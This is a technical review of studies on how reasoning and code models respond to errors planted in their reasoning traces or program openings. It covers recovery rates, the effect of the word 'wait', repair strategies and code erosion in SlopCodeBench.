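In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the start of a reasoning model's solution matters a great deal, even though the model can write thousands of tokens in which to recover from an early mistake. They collected 64 traces (texts of the model's private reasoning) for each of 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They counted everything before the word "Alternatively" as the first step and had the model answer from that step alone. The model's final accuracy was 40 points lower on average when this early answer was wrong than when it was right.

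A hard problem could lead to both a bad opening and a bad ending without one causing the other. Liao and colleagues sorted the problems into three groups by difficulty and still found a gap, of 43 points in the hardest third of the accuracy range and 33 in the easiest, but such broad groups control for difficulty only roughly.

They therefore also planted errors, using the model's finished, correct write-up rather than an ordinary first step. They deleted the boxed answer and any sentences that gave it away, then changed the remaining answer by 1 or 10. They put this text at the start of a new trace, added "Alternatively" and let the model continue. In one example, the write-up correctly derives the fraction 100/13 but then adds the numerator and denominator to get 103 instead of 113.

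When the correct answer in the write-ups was replaced with a wrong one, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 94.8% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. Qwen3-8B therefore went wrong more than a quarter of the time even when given a complete correct solution. How much each model went on to write depended little on whether the write-up was correct. Qwen3-8B wrote about 7,900 further tokens after a correct write-up and 8,100 after a wrong one, while the other model wrote about 950 and 1,100.

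The planted mistake comes early in the trace, but it is in the last line of a complete solution, as were the most harmful errors in the four-step word problems. To correct it, the model has to reconsider a solution that looks finished. The experiment shows how strongly a ready-made wrong answer can influence a model, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a model miscalculates in its first few lines.

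Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark, LaBoR, from the actual beginnings of solution attempts. They had the 7-billion-parameter model start on competition problems and kept the openings that led it to a wrong answer. They then discarded every opening from which that model or a larger model from the same family recovered, and kept one for each of 53 problems. Even after this filtering, most of the eight models they tested scored only 3.7 to 11.4 points lower than when they started from scratch, a difference of about two to six problems. The largest, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing. The problems are hard, with a best score of 47.2%, so the models had less accuracy to lose. Still, an unfinished bad start seems to do much less harm than a finished argument that ends in a wrong answer.

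Many systems solve a problem dozens of times and take the most common answer. If a bad opening predicts a wrong answer, these systems can save computation by abandoning some attempts early. Liao and colleagues generated 64 openings of 512 tokens each, scored them with a process reward model, and finished only the 16 best. Compared with finishing all 64, this reduced computation by about 70% and changed average accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.1 points across four models.

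Most of this saving comes from finishing a quarter as many solutions. On the 2024 AIME problems, the smallest model used 781,000 tokens per problem for 64 solutions. Sixteen solutions would take about 195,000, and the 48 discarded openings add 25,000, which gives the 220,000 that Liao and colleagues report. The reward model chooses which 16 to finish. It needs enough text to do this, and openings of 256 tokens gave worse results. The method also needs a reward model suited to the subject, and the one used here was trained only on mathematics.

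### Disturbing a model's own reasoning

The widest set of tests is by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They tested nine open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine had solved, and on 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. They cut each model's own reasoning trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, altered it and had the model continue eight times. They counted a model as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations gave the right answer.

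Two of the seven alterations were meant to be harmless. One added a correct next step written by another model, and the other paraphrased the solution so far. Two others added noise, either by scattering random characters through the latest step or by replacing that step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The remaining three were adversarial and inserted a plausible but wrong next step, a made-up mathematical fact, or the first sentence of a train of thought on an unrelated topic.

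The models recovered from nearly all of these disturbances. They did somewhat worse when the disturbance came early, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Its accuracy on the logic problems was 63.4% after one wrong step and 45.6% after five, with a paragraph of its own reasoning between wrong steps. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.1%. The small model's decline resembles the self-conditioning seen in the running total, but the accuracy of several larger models hardly changed.

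Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another's disturbed trace, 30% of the way through. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it took over from the smallest model. The smallest model recovered on 67.1% when it took over from QwQ-32B, compared with 65.3% when it continued its own trace. Recovery evidently depends far more on which model continues the trace than on which model began it.

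Models use extra tokens to recover. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote traces 9% to 32% longer than the originals. A Wikipedia paragraph made the traces of seven models 53% to 167% longer and those of the other two more than 600% longer. One of those two, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote traces about 400% longer even after a correct step, so not all of its extra text can come from recovery.

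The position of a wrong step also affects the length of the trace, in the opposite direction from its effect on accuracy. Averaged over all nine models, a wrong step made the trace 41% longer if it came a tenth of the way through and 68% longer if it came nine tenths of the way through. Without the mistake, a model would have had only the last tenth left to write at the later point, so the models must have gone back over a good deal of finished work.

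### The use of "wait"

Right after a disturbance, the models often wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". In a problem that asks for a two-digit number, von Recum and colleagues inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number formed by putting a 5 in front of it. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the wording of the problem.

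The researchers had a language model classify the 20 sentences after each disturbance. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped after a disturbance and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in traces that ended with the right answer.

The paraphrasing results hint that expressing doubt helps the models reason. Paraphrasing a trace removed most of its hesitations, leaving doubt in about 7% of sentences, and the models then continued in the same confident tone. It lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the hostile alterations, although a language-model judge rated the rewritten reasoning equivalent to the original in 92% to 98% of sampled traces. Paraphrasing also changes other things, so this doesn't prove that the missing doubt caused the drop in accuracy.

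A more direct test adds the word "Wait" after the disturbance. On the logic problems, this improved recovery from an unrelated opening sentence by 20.5 points when that sentence came early in the trace and by 6.7 points when it came late. After a wrong reasoning step, the gain was less than one point at every position, but most models already recovered from wrong steps and had little room to improve. The word seems most useful for returning a model to its own problem after unrelated text.

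In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted longer passages at the start of the reasoning of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used four kinds of passage: empty rambling, reasoning about another question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and a full attempt that ended in a wrong answer. In the worst case, the models lost 92% of their normal accuracy. When asked, the large models could almost always tell that a passage was about a different question, yet they continued from the same passage when it appeared in their own reasoning.

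Yang and colleagues read 30 failures in which the largest model had received a short irrelevant passage. In 29 of them, the model stopped at least once to reconsider, but it only reconsidered details of the wrong problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a complete wrong solution or a complete solution to the altered question raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but to at most about half of what the models achieved from scratch.

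Whether a model recovers from a planted mistake may depend on which model wrote the opening of the solution. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted an error in the first 100 tokens of GSM8K solutions. An early version of QwQ-32B then solved 66.4% of the problems if it had written the opening itself, but only 24.0% if another model had. Silver and colleagues suspect that its self-checking depends on a familiar style. The origin of the opening made almost no difference for DeepSeek-R1, which solved 89.3% and 87.0%. Models without special training for reasoning also sometimes wrote "However" or "Hold on" and corrected themselves, so reasoning training probably strengthens an existing tendency to self-correct.

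Models can recover from a planted mistake without showing any doubt. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In 55% to 78% of cases on GSM8K, the reasoning ended with a wrong conclusion but the model then gave the right answer. In one case, the reasoning concluded $20 and the model answered $18. The models openly corrected the slip in fewer than 6% of cases. The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question, which suggests that the models weren't just solving the problem again.

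### Why the results differ

Two experiments on GSM8K show how much the effect of a planted error depends on the error itself. In Silver and colleagues' experiment, planted errors reduced the accuracy of Gemma 2 27B from 90.8% to 12.1%. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in the solutions of the smaller Gemma 2 9B, and only 3.9% of its continuations ended in a wrong answer. It is very unlikely that the smaller model is so much better at correcting itself.

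Jia and Mu changed a single number or operator, as Zhang and colleagues had done. Silver and colleagues altered the opening with a much larger language model, which could also change the meaning of a phrase, for example from "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". An altered digit may conflict with nearby numbers that are still correct. When the model misreads the question, for example by taking £3 to be the price of a roll, every line that follows from the misreading is consistent with it, so only rereading the question can expose the mistake. This probably explains much of the difference between the studies. The model is even more likely to follow a finished argument with a wrong answer, because it then has both a consistent text and a result to copy.

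The amount of text left after the error also matters. Silver and colleagues always planted their error within the first 100 tokens, and models kept more of their normal accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, than on the easier GSM8K. Llama 3.3 70B kept 70% on MATH-500 and 45% on GSM8K. Based on solution lengths that Zhang and colleagues measured for a smaller Llama model, 100 tokens is about half of a typical GSM8K solution but only a fifth of a typical MATH-500 solution. The competition problems may therefore have left models more text in which to recover.

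Early mistakes can do more harm than late ones, even though they leave more room for correction. When Jia and Mu planted errors a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a solution, 33.5%, 27.4% and 22.5% of the continuations, respectively, ended in a wrong answer. A late mistake has fewer lines depending on it and more correct work before it. In the long traces of reasoning models, that work may already include the answer. Liao and colleagues found that models wrote for about as long after a correct opening as after an incorrect one, so much of a typical trace comes after the model has solved the problem. Nonsense inserted 90% of the way through therefore interrupts a second or third check, and the model only has to return to a result it already has.

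In a four-step word problem, by contrast, the answer first appears in the last line, and a mistake there replaces it. So "late" means something different in the two kinds of text. This difference doesn't explain all the findings. In the main results of Zhang and colleagues, an error in the third of four steps did twice as much harm as one in the second, while Jia and Mu found less harm from a mistake three quarters of the way through than from one halfway. Their problems included multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, where a planted sentence may assert a wrong answer. In most of these comparisons, a later mistake also leaves the model fewer steps in which to correct it. The wrong operators in the last step of two-step and three-step solutions are an exception, but the longer problems may also have been harder.

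The choice of problems can change the result more than the position of the mistake does. Jia and Mu used only problems that the model had solved, but some were from sets that were generally hard for it. When they changed numbers in a multistep arithmetic task from a difficult benchmark, 64.5% of the continuations reached a wrong answer, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. By their calculation, which covers changes to single steps but not to whole finished arguments, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains, and the kind of change for 0.8%. The kind of change still made a large difference on the arithmetic task, where misleading sentences led to wrong answers only about a fifth of the time.

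Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all their models could solve, including the one with 1.5 billion parameters. These problems must have been fairly easy for a 32-billion-parameter model, so its near-perfect recovery is weak evidence of how well it recovers on problems at the edge of its ability. LaBoR has the opposite bias, because Liao and colleagues chose openings that were hard to recover from.

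Larger models usually recover better. In the GSM8K tests by Silver and colleagues, the three models with fewer than 30 billion parameters solved about 10% of problems after the planted error, two ordinary models with 70 billion or more solved a little over 40%, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 89.3%. Training matters too, since QwQ did better than ordinary models more than twice its size. The exception comes from the study by Yang and colleagues, in which the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest after a short irrelevant passage. The larger models were more likely to continue on the irrelevant topic, much as they continued patterns of mistakes in the running total.

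All these experiments use mistakes that somebody else chose, and a model's own may be harder to correct. Phan and colleagues also looked at GSM8K solutions without planted mistakes. Their 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of problems and still gave the right answer on 1.9%, or about one in nine of those cases. The other models did so less often. After planted mistakes, the R1 models gave the right answer despite a wrong conclusion in more than half of all cases. The comparison is not quite fair, because models make their own mistakes mostly on problems they find difficult, whereas an experimenter can plant one in a problem the model would otherwise have solved. But it suggests that recovery rates from planted mistakes overstate how often models recover in ordinary use. Silver and colleagues propose a better test, which is to plant a wrong continuation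 that the model itself considers probable. They couldn't run it because the online services they used didn't show the models' probabilities.

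## Programs completed from a faulty opening

When a model writes a wrong number in a word problem, it can write "wait" and compute it again, and only the final answer counts. In a program every line runs, so a faulty line is still executed even if the model points out the mistake in a later comment.

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave models the first lines of a short program with one operator reversed, such as a minus in place of a plus, and had them write the rest. They made 1,896 such tasks from HumanEval. The reversed operator lowered the score of CodeGen-2B, a code model with 2 billion parameters, by more than fifty points, whereas a flipped bit in the first token had lowered small models' HumanEval scores by about four.

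The experiment is dated. CodeGen was released in 2022, could only add text to the end of a program, and could not run what it wrote. But because it could only add text, the experiment shows how a faulty opening affects a program when the model cannot revise it.

### A balance with the wrong sign

One of the problems gives a list of deposits and withdrawals on a bank account that starts at zero. The function has to return True if the balance ever falls below zero, and False otherwise. The sound opening adds each operation to the balance and begins a check. In the faulty opening, the plus in the fourth line has become a minus:

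```python
def below_zero(operations):
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance -= op
        if balance < 0:
```

The usual completion returns True if the check is met and False after the loop. With the minus sign in place, this fails immediately, because a deposit of 1 sets the variable to −1 and the function reports an overdraft.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Joint Rewriting and Completion of Code* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) includes a different completion from CodeGen-2B. Under the check, the model wrote "return False", then added a second check that returns True if the balance is zero or more. It seems to have detected the reversed sign and swapped the two answers to compensate, but the function is still wrong. Given deposits of 1 and 2 and then a withdrawal of 4, it returns False after the first deposit, although the account ends up overdrawn by 1.

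The model could still have completed the program correctly, because the variable holds the true balance with its sign reversed. It could have made the existing check do nothing, added a second check that returns True when the variable is above zero, and returned False after the loop. This program would pass every test, though a programmer would rather change the minus back to a plus.

### Why a bad opening was worse than none

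CodeGen-2B's programs passed all their tests 54.9% of the time when the model was given a sound opening, 3.1% when the opening was faulty, and 9.3% when the model was given only the problem description.

A sound opening already contains much of the solution, which is why the model did almost six times as well with one as without. A faulty opening contains nearly as much, but the model has to keep the fault and find an ending that works around it. This is harder than the original problem, partly because few programmers have written such an ending. A model that starts without an opening can use whatever solution is most familiar.

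Often the model ignored the fault and wrote the ending that would have suited the sound opening. Dinh and colleagues found at least one case of this in 90% of the problems. In other cases, such as the bank balance, the model changed its ending but failed to work around the fault. The researchers also attached endings written for faulty openings to the sound ones, and 40.8% of the resulting programs passed. So a large share of these endings, like the correct arithmetic that follows a wrong number of rolls, were sound in themselves and only the opening was faulty.

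Larger models recovered more often, but they still did worse with a faulty opening than with none. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, CodeGen-16B had a pass rate of 63.4% with sound openings, 17.5% with faulty ones and 30.4% with none. For StarCoder, an open model of similar size, the rates were 18.2% with faulty openings and 35.4% with none. The gap between a faulty opening and none widened with size, from 6 points in the 2B model to 13 in CodeGen-16B, because a bigger model gains more from starting afresh.

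### When half a program is wrong

To define a potential bug, Dinh and colleagues start with a working program, cut it in two, and change a short stretch of the first part. The changed stretch is a potential bug if the program fails its tests when the changed first part is joined to the original second part. The definition therefore depends on the original ending. They stress that only a complete program can be buggy. With the awkward ending described above, for example, the minus in the bank program isn't a bug.

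This makes it hard to say what a check on the opening should test for. Testing whether any correct ending exists would pass almost every opening, including the library program's table with one title per borrower. A correct ending is nearly always possible because, in Python for example, a model can usually leave a faulty function in place and define another with the same name below it, which replaces the first.

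A check on the opening could instead test whether the model is likely to complete the program correctly. This is closer to what a user wants to know, but the result is a probability that varies by model. The check could also compare the opening with a reference solution, but someone who has the solution doesn't need the model, and the comparison would reject openings that lead to a different correct program.

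Wang and colleagues measured something like the second of these. They had CodeGen-16B write 100 endings for each opening, and counted the opening as unrecoverable if none of them passed the tests. Faulty openings were recoverable less often than sound ones on all three sets of problems. This method is impractical as an early check, because judging a few lines requires generating 100 complete programs and running them against a test suite.

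A programmer who saw the minus would object immediately, without running the program. But she would be guessing the rest of the program from the name "balance" and the task description, whereas the bakery's first line can be judged without guessing what follows. Her guess is a good one because hardly anybody would write the awkward ending. Such a guess is much less reliable when the opening is a choice of data structure, because many reasonable endings might suit it.

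### Discard, repair now or repair later

Dinh and colleagues tried three remedies. The first discards the opening and has the model write the whole program from the description. The second replaces a line in the opening to which another model assigns a low probability, and then has the original model continue. The third has the model finish the program and then passes the result to a repair tool.

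On the reversed operators, CodeGen-2B had a pass rate of 9.3% after discarding the opening, 24.9% with early repair and 23.6% with late repair. For a smaller CodeGen model with 350 million parameters, the figures were 4.7%, 14.1% and 22.5%. Both kinds of repair more than doubled the pass rate compared with discarding the opening, and the smaller model did best with late repair.

Wang and colleagues also built a more realistic set, buggy-FixEval, from programs that people had submitted to online programming problems. Its 292 openings come from rejected submissions, which the researchers compared with accepted ones, so the faults are mistakes the programmers made themselves. The table gives the reported pass rates for both sets, in per cent.

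| Faulty openings | Model | Continue as is | Discard | Repair, then finish | Finish, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed operator | CodeGen-2B | 3.1 | 9.3 | 24.9 | 23.6 |
| Reversed operator | InCoder-6B | 1.0 | 6.9 | 16.4 | 25.2 |
| Reversed operator | CodeGen-16B | 17.5 | 30.4 | 24.5 | 27.1 |
| Reversed operator | StarCoder | 18.2 | 35.4 | 26.4 | 25.2 |
| Real submissions | CodeGen-2B | 4.3 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
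| Real submissions | InCoder-6B | 1.8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Real submissions | CodeGen-16B | 16.4 | 28.2 | 21.6 | 18.3 |
| Real submissions | StarCoder | 17.1 | 29.9 | 22.1 | 21.0 |

The best remedy for reversed operators depends on the model. With real mistakes, discarding the opening works best for all four models, followed by early repair and then late repair. For CodeGen-2B, late repair is hardly better here than doing nothing.

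The repair tool probably explains most of this change. It finds one wrong token and replaces it, and a reversed operator is a single wrong token. Rejected programs written by people can have errors in several places or be missing a line. When Wang and colleagues introduced faults by deleting code, the tool almost never helped, because there was no wrong token to find.

The tool also benefits when the model doesn't react to the fault. If the model writes the ordinary ending below the minus, only one token is wrong, and replacing it fixes the program. But a late repair that only restored the operator could reach only about 40.8%, the share of endings that worked with the sound opening. A perfect early repair would give CodeGen-2B the sound opening to continue from, so it would score 54.9%. The difference of about 14 points is a rough estimate of how much the score drops when the model writes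 the rest of the program around a fault. It is a better guide to the effect of timing than the scores in the table, where the early and late repairs use different tools.

In *Executing as You Generate*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the timing of a repair matters when the same model does the repairing. They collected crashed programs written by seven models, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model then tried to fix its own program after seeing the error message and either the whole program or only the part up to the crash. On three sets of data-analysis and plotting tasks, all seven models removed the error more often when they saw only the part up to the crash, by 2 to 44 percentage points. The crash typically came about 35% of the way through, so most of the full program was code that built on the fault. Sun and colleagues suspect that this code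 ties the model to its original plan.

On a fourth set, which tests whether models use the right functions for a given version of a library, early repair gave no such advantage. Two models did equally well either way, one gained slightly and four did worse, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini by 15 points. The measure is also lenient, because it counts a repair as successful if the same error doesn't recur, even if the answer is wrong. The method also depends on the program crashing, and the bank program never crashes, with or without the minus.

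### Most openings are not faulty

Every opening in the table is faulty, but in practice a programming assistant is given openings that aren't labeled as faulty or sound. Wang and colleagues therefore also applied the repairs to sound openings. CodeGen-2B's pass rate on HumanEval fell from 54.9% to 49.6% with early repair and to 22.7% with late repair, because the tools changed code that had been correct.

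Whether a remedy is worth applying to every opening depends on *f*, the share of openings that are faulty. On these figures, CodeGen-2B's average pass rate is 54.9(1 − *f*) + 3.1*f* if all openings are left alone and 49.6(1 − *f*) + 24.9*f* with early repair. Early repair therefore gives a higher average pass rate than leaving them alone when more than about 20% of the openings contain a reversed operator. The threshold is 61% for late repair and 88% for discarding.

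For the real submissions, the threshold for early repair rises to 70%. Discarding performs best in the lower half of the table, but for CodeGen-2B it would reduce the overall pass rate there unless about 87% of openings were faulty. The ranking of the remedies on faulty code is therefore a poor guide to what a tool should do with code in general, unless the tool can distinguish faulty code from sound code. The definition of a potential bug makes that distinction difficult to draw early.

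### Newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the 1,896 tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. Some recent experiments are similar, but each differs from the original in an important way.

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025), models completed Java code starting just before a line that had once contained a bug. GPT-4 wrote the correct line 12% of the time, compared with 30% for ordinary code. Across seven models, correct and buggy lines were about equally common, and 44% of the buggy ones matched the historical bug exactly. This is weak evidence about errors that spread from one line to the next, because the opening contained no known fault and the models may have remembered the old version from their training data.

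In *Coding in a Bubble?*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and Kimi-K2 code that would be correct elsewhere but was wrong for the program it had to fit into. One example combines two status flags, numbers in which each binary digit stands for a setting. The supplied code adds them. This works for 1 and 2, but 1 plus 1 gives 2, which is a different flag. The right operation is a bitwise "or", which leaves 1 combined with 1 as 1. All four models kept the plus. GPT-4o filled in the right operator when the researchers left it blank, and corrected the operator when they used a minus, which is wrong in any context.

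Across the benchmark, the pass rate was 23% lower on average with the faulty code than with blanks in its place. For Kimi-K2, it was 55.8% instead of 70.8%. A blank marks the place to look, which exaggerates the difference somewhat, but the models also did about 10% worse with the faulty code than with faults that were wrong in any context. In nearly 60% of the 1,250 failures the researchers read, the model had copied the fault without any sign of noticing it. It gave the copied tokens an average probability of 98%.

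So wrong code can still be worse than missing code, at least in models from 2024 and 2025. The effect is much smaller than in CodeGen-2B, whose pass rate with a faulty opening was a third of its rate with no opening, although that comparison removed the whole opening rather than only the faulty spots. Zhang and colleagues also had each model generate a share of the faults. Relative to its usual performance, each model ranked last of the four on the faults it had generated. This is further evidence that models have more trouble correcting their own mistakes than mistakes someone else has planted.

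### A model that can edit its opening

A current coding agent works on files, so it can change a bad opening as easily as continue from it. A reasoning model can also draft and discard a program before showing a result. On this view, the 3.1% is an artefact of tools that could only add to the end of a program.

The ability to edit does make a large difference when the model knows there is something to fix. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in 22 machine-learning projects and asked agents, which could change any file and run any command, to find and fix them. The best solve rate was 95% with one bug per project and 9% in the hardest tier, which had around 50 bugs. If an agent had a 95% chance of fixing each bug independently, it would fix all 50 about 8% of the time, so the compounding model happens to fit these two figures well. Two figures can't show that the bugs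 are independent, though, and they wouldn't be if one bug hid another.

Before agents were common, Wang and colleagues trained models to treat the opening as a hint. The models rewrote the whole program, cut their output to the length of the original opening, and repeated this for three rounds. The training data contained almost as many sound openings as faulty ones, so that the models would learn when to leave code alone. With reversed operators in the opening, CodeGen-16B passed 33.2% when it could rewrite the code, compared with 17.5% when it could only continue and 30.4% when it started from nothing. On sound openings it lost less than 4 points. In the larger models, rewriting the opening therefore improved test results only slightly over discarding it. Its main advantage was that the finished program stayed closer to what the user had written.

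But a model that can edit code must still detect the fault. The four models Zhang and colleagues tested could change the code they received, but they corrected only about half of the faults. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) found that a stronger model revising a weak draft could keep the draft's brittle structure even when it was, in principle, able to solve the problem alone, whereas a scaffold with no algorithm in it sometimes helped. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that small code models similarly make local edits to their own failed programs, but would reconsider the solution if given the problem afresh.

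The same weakness appears in frontier agents of late 2026. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), every agent tested carried security flaws from existing code into the code it added. The agents had the relevant knowledge. When they later reviewed their own work, they identified the flaws in 69.9% of reviews on average, and in 76.5% of cases they attributed the unsafe choice to following the existing code. Warning them not to copy bugs did not eliminate the problem. In 2023, Dinh and colleagues suggested that an assistant that suspects a fault in the user's draft should propose a change instead of completing the draft as it is. For these agents, that would mean reviewing the existing code before building on it.

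## A code base that an agent extends again and again

Code that was correct when written can cause trouble later. Suppose the library from the first section limits each borrower to one book at a time. A table with one title per borrower is correct, and a program that uses it passes every test. A year later the library raises the limit to five, and the table has to change along with every function that uses it. Programmers use the term "technical debt", or "design debt", for the extra work caused by an earlier design.

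Coding agents can run up this kind of debt when they build on their own work for a long time. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measured how their code changes as the requirements grow. ("Slop" is slang for low-quality output in large amounts.)

### One specification after another

The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it gets new requirements and the folder as it left it. It no longer has the earlier conversation, so it has to work out from the files what it did before.

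The specifications describe only what goes into the program and what comes out. They name no internal functions, and the agent sees a few examples but none of the tests. A visible test that called a function named "parse_rule" would give away part of the design. Visible tests would also reveal awkward cases that the agent is supposed to infer. The hidden tests run the program from outside, so they work with any design the agent chooses.

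A checkpoint is strictly solved if the program passes all its tests, including those from earlier checkpoints. An old bug therefore stops the agent from strictly solving checkpoints until the agent repairs it. In the running total, a run counted as a failure permanently after its first mistake. The isolated score leaves out the earlier tests, and the core score counts only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows.

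### A search tool that outgrows text search

In one problem, code_search, the agent builds a tool that finds patterns in source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool searches Python files for exact strings or regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds patterns with placeholders, so that "$X == $X" finds any place where a program compares something with itself. Since $X may stand for a single name or a long nested expression, the tool has to parse the code to find where each expression begins and ends. The fourth checkpoint adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

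A tool that only searches text can pass every test at the first checkpoint, but it has no obvious place for a parser. Orlanski and colleagues also point out that an agent can avoid rewrites at the second and fifth checkpoints by starting with a general interface for languages instead of writing Python-specific logic into the tool. In one solution, the main search function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint. Inside one loop, it branched on the kind of rule and then on where the matches came from. Adding another kind of rule would probably have meant changing both sets of branches.

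Text search meets the full specification at the first checkpoint, so nobody has a reason to object to it, as they would to the wrong number of rolls in the bakery problem. If the user never wanted placeholders, text search would be the better choice because it is simpler. Whether the design was a mistake depends on requirements that don't exist yet. Unlike a miscalculation, design debt doesn't produce a wrong result by itself, but it makes the next change larger, which gives the agent more chances to break something.

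### Two measures of messy code

Orlanski and colleagues measure structural erosion, which is the concentration of a program's complexity in a few complicated functions. They start from cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of places where a function can branch, plus one. Each function gets a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code).

Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose the library program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 12, and four functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 3. The long function weighs 12 × √100 = 120, and the four short ones weigh 3 × √25 = 15 each, for a total of 60. Erosion is 120 / 180, or about 0.67. If the agent splits the long function into four short ones, each with a complexity of 10 or less, erosion drops to zero even though the code still contains every branch.

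Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate code elsewhere in the program. For example, one code_search solution checks whether a list of matches is empty before adding it to a longer list. The check is unnecessary because adding an empty list changes nothing. If 40 of a program's 200 lines match such patterns, 30 are duplicates, and 10 are both, verbosity is (40 + 30 − 10) / 200, or 0.30.

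A high verbosity score doesn't always mean the code is bad. The widely used transformers library scores 0.45, about the same as the average agent program, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

### From the first checkpoint to the last

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In the forge problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92, which made its weight in the erosion formula about 18 times as large. The first version parsed command-line options with a standard Python module, while the last used a hand-written loop with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

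The share of checkpoints at which agents passed all core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. The share at which they passed all new tests fell by a larger proportion, from roughly 26% to 7%. Crashed runs may account for part of both declines, because every checkpoint after a crash counts as a failure. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. No model solved every checkpoint of any problem.

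For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured erosion in 473 Python projects written by human programmers. It averaged 0.34, half the agents' 0.68, and grew about a fifth as fast from one sampled version to the next. The growth rates are hard to compare because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program, while a single change to a mature project may affect only a few lines.

Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, also includes models released since the paper. The table shows a selection as of November 2026. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools. Solve rates are percentages of all 196 checkpoints, and erosion and verbosity are averages over a run.

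| Model | Harness | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Claude Code | 3.6 | 7.1 | 29.6 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi CLI | 4.6 | 9.7 | 39.8 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenCode | 5.6 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| GLM 5.1 | Claude Code | 9.7 | 13.8 | 40.3 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 9.7 | 20.9 | 67.3 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
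| GPT 5.5 | Codex | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 6 Sol | Codex | 13.3 | 28.1 | 68.4 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 13.3 | 27.6 | 72.5 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 12.8 | 27.6 | 71.9 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Codex | 16.3 | 31.6 | 69.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The harness can greatly affect whether the program works while barely affecting how eroded its code is. GLM 5.1 passed the core tests twice as often in Claude Code as in OpenCode, but erosion was nearly the same in both.

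The record for strict solving has risen slowly, from 14.8% to 16.3%, or three more checkpoints out of 196. Verbosity has fallen in the best new models, but erosion varies widely, and GPT 6 Sol's is as high as Opus 4.6's. The four newest models in the table ran at a higher reasoning setting than the others, which may explain some of the improvement. At a medium setting, Opus 5.5's erosion was 0.70 instead of 0.50, but it solved slightly more checkpoints (14.3%) than at the higher one. The leaderboard gives only averages, so it can't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next.

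### Asking for cleaner code

In the paper's main runs, the prompt contained little more than an instruction to implement the specification completely. Orlanski and colleagues also tested three GPT models with two prompts meant to improve code quality. One listed habits to avoid, such as huge functions and needless checks, and the other instructed the agent to plan first and tidy up at the end.

The list of bad habits lowered GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The prompts mostly improved the starting level, but the code still got worse by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, about as fast as before. Only GPT 5.4 with the list of bad habits produced code that improved from start to finish. Strict solve rates fell by an average of 2.4 points with the list and 3.6 with the planning prompt. The drop with the list amounts to fewer than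 five checkpoints, so it could be chance.

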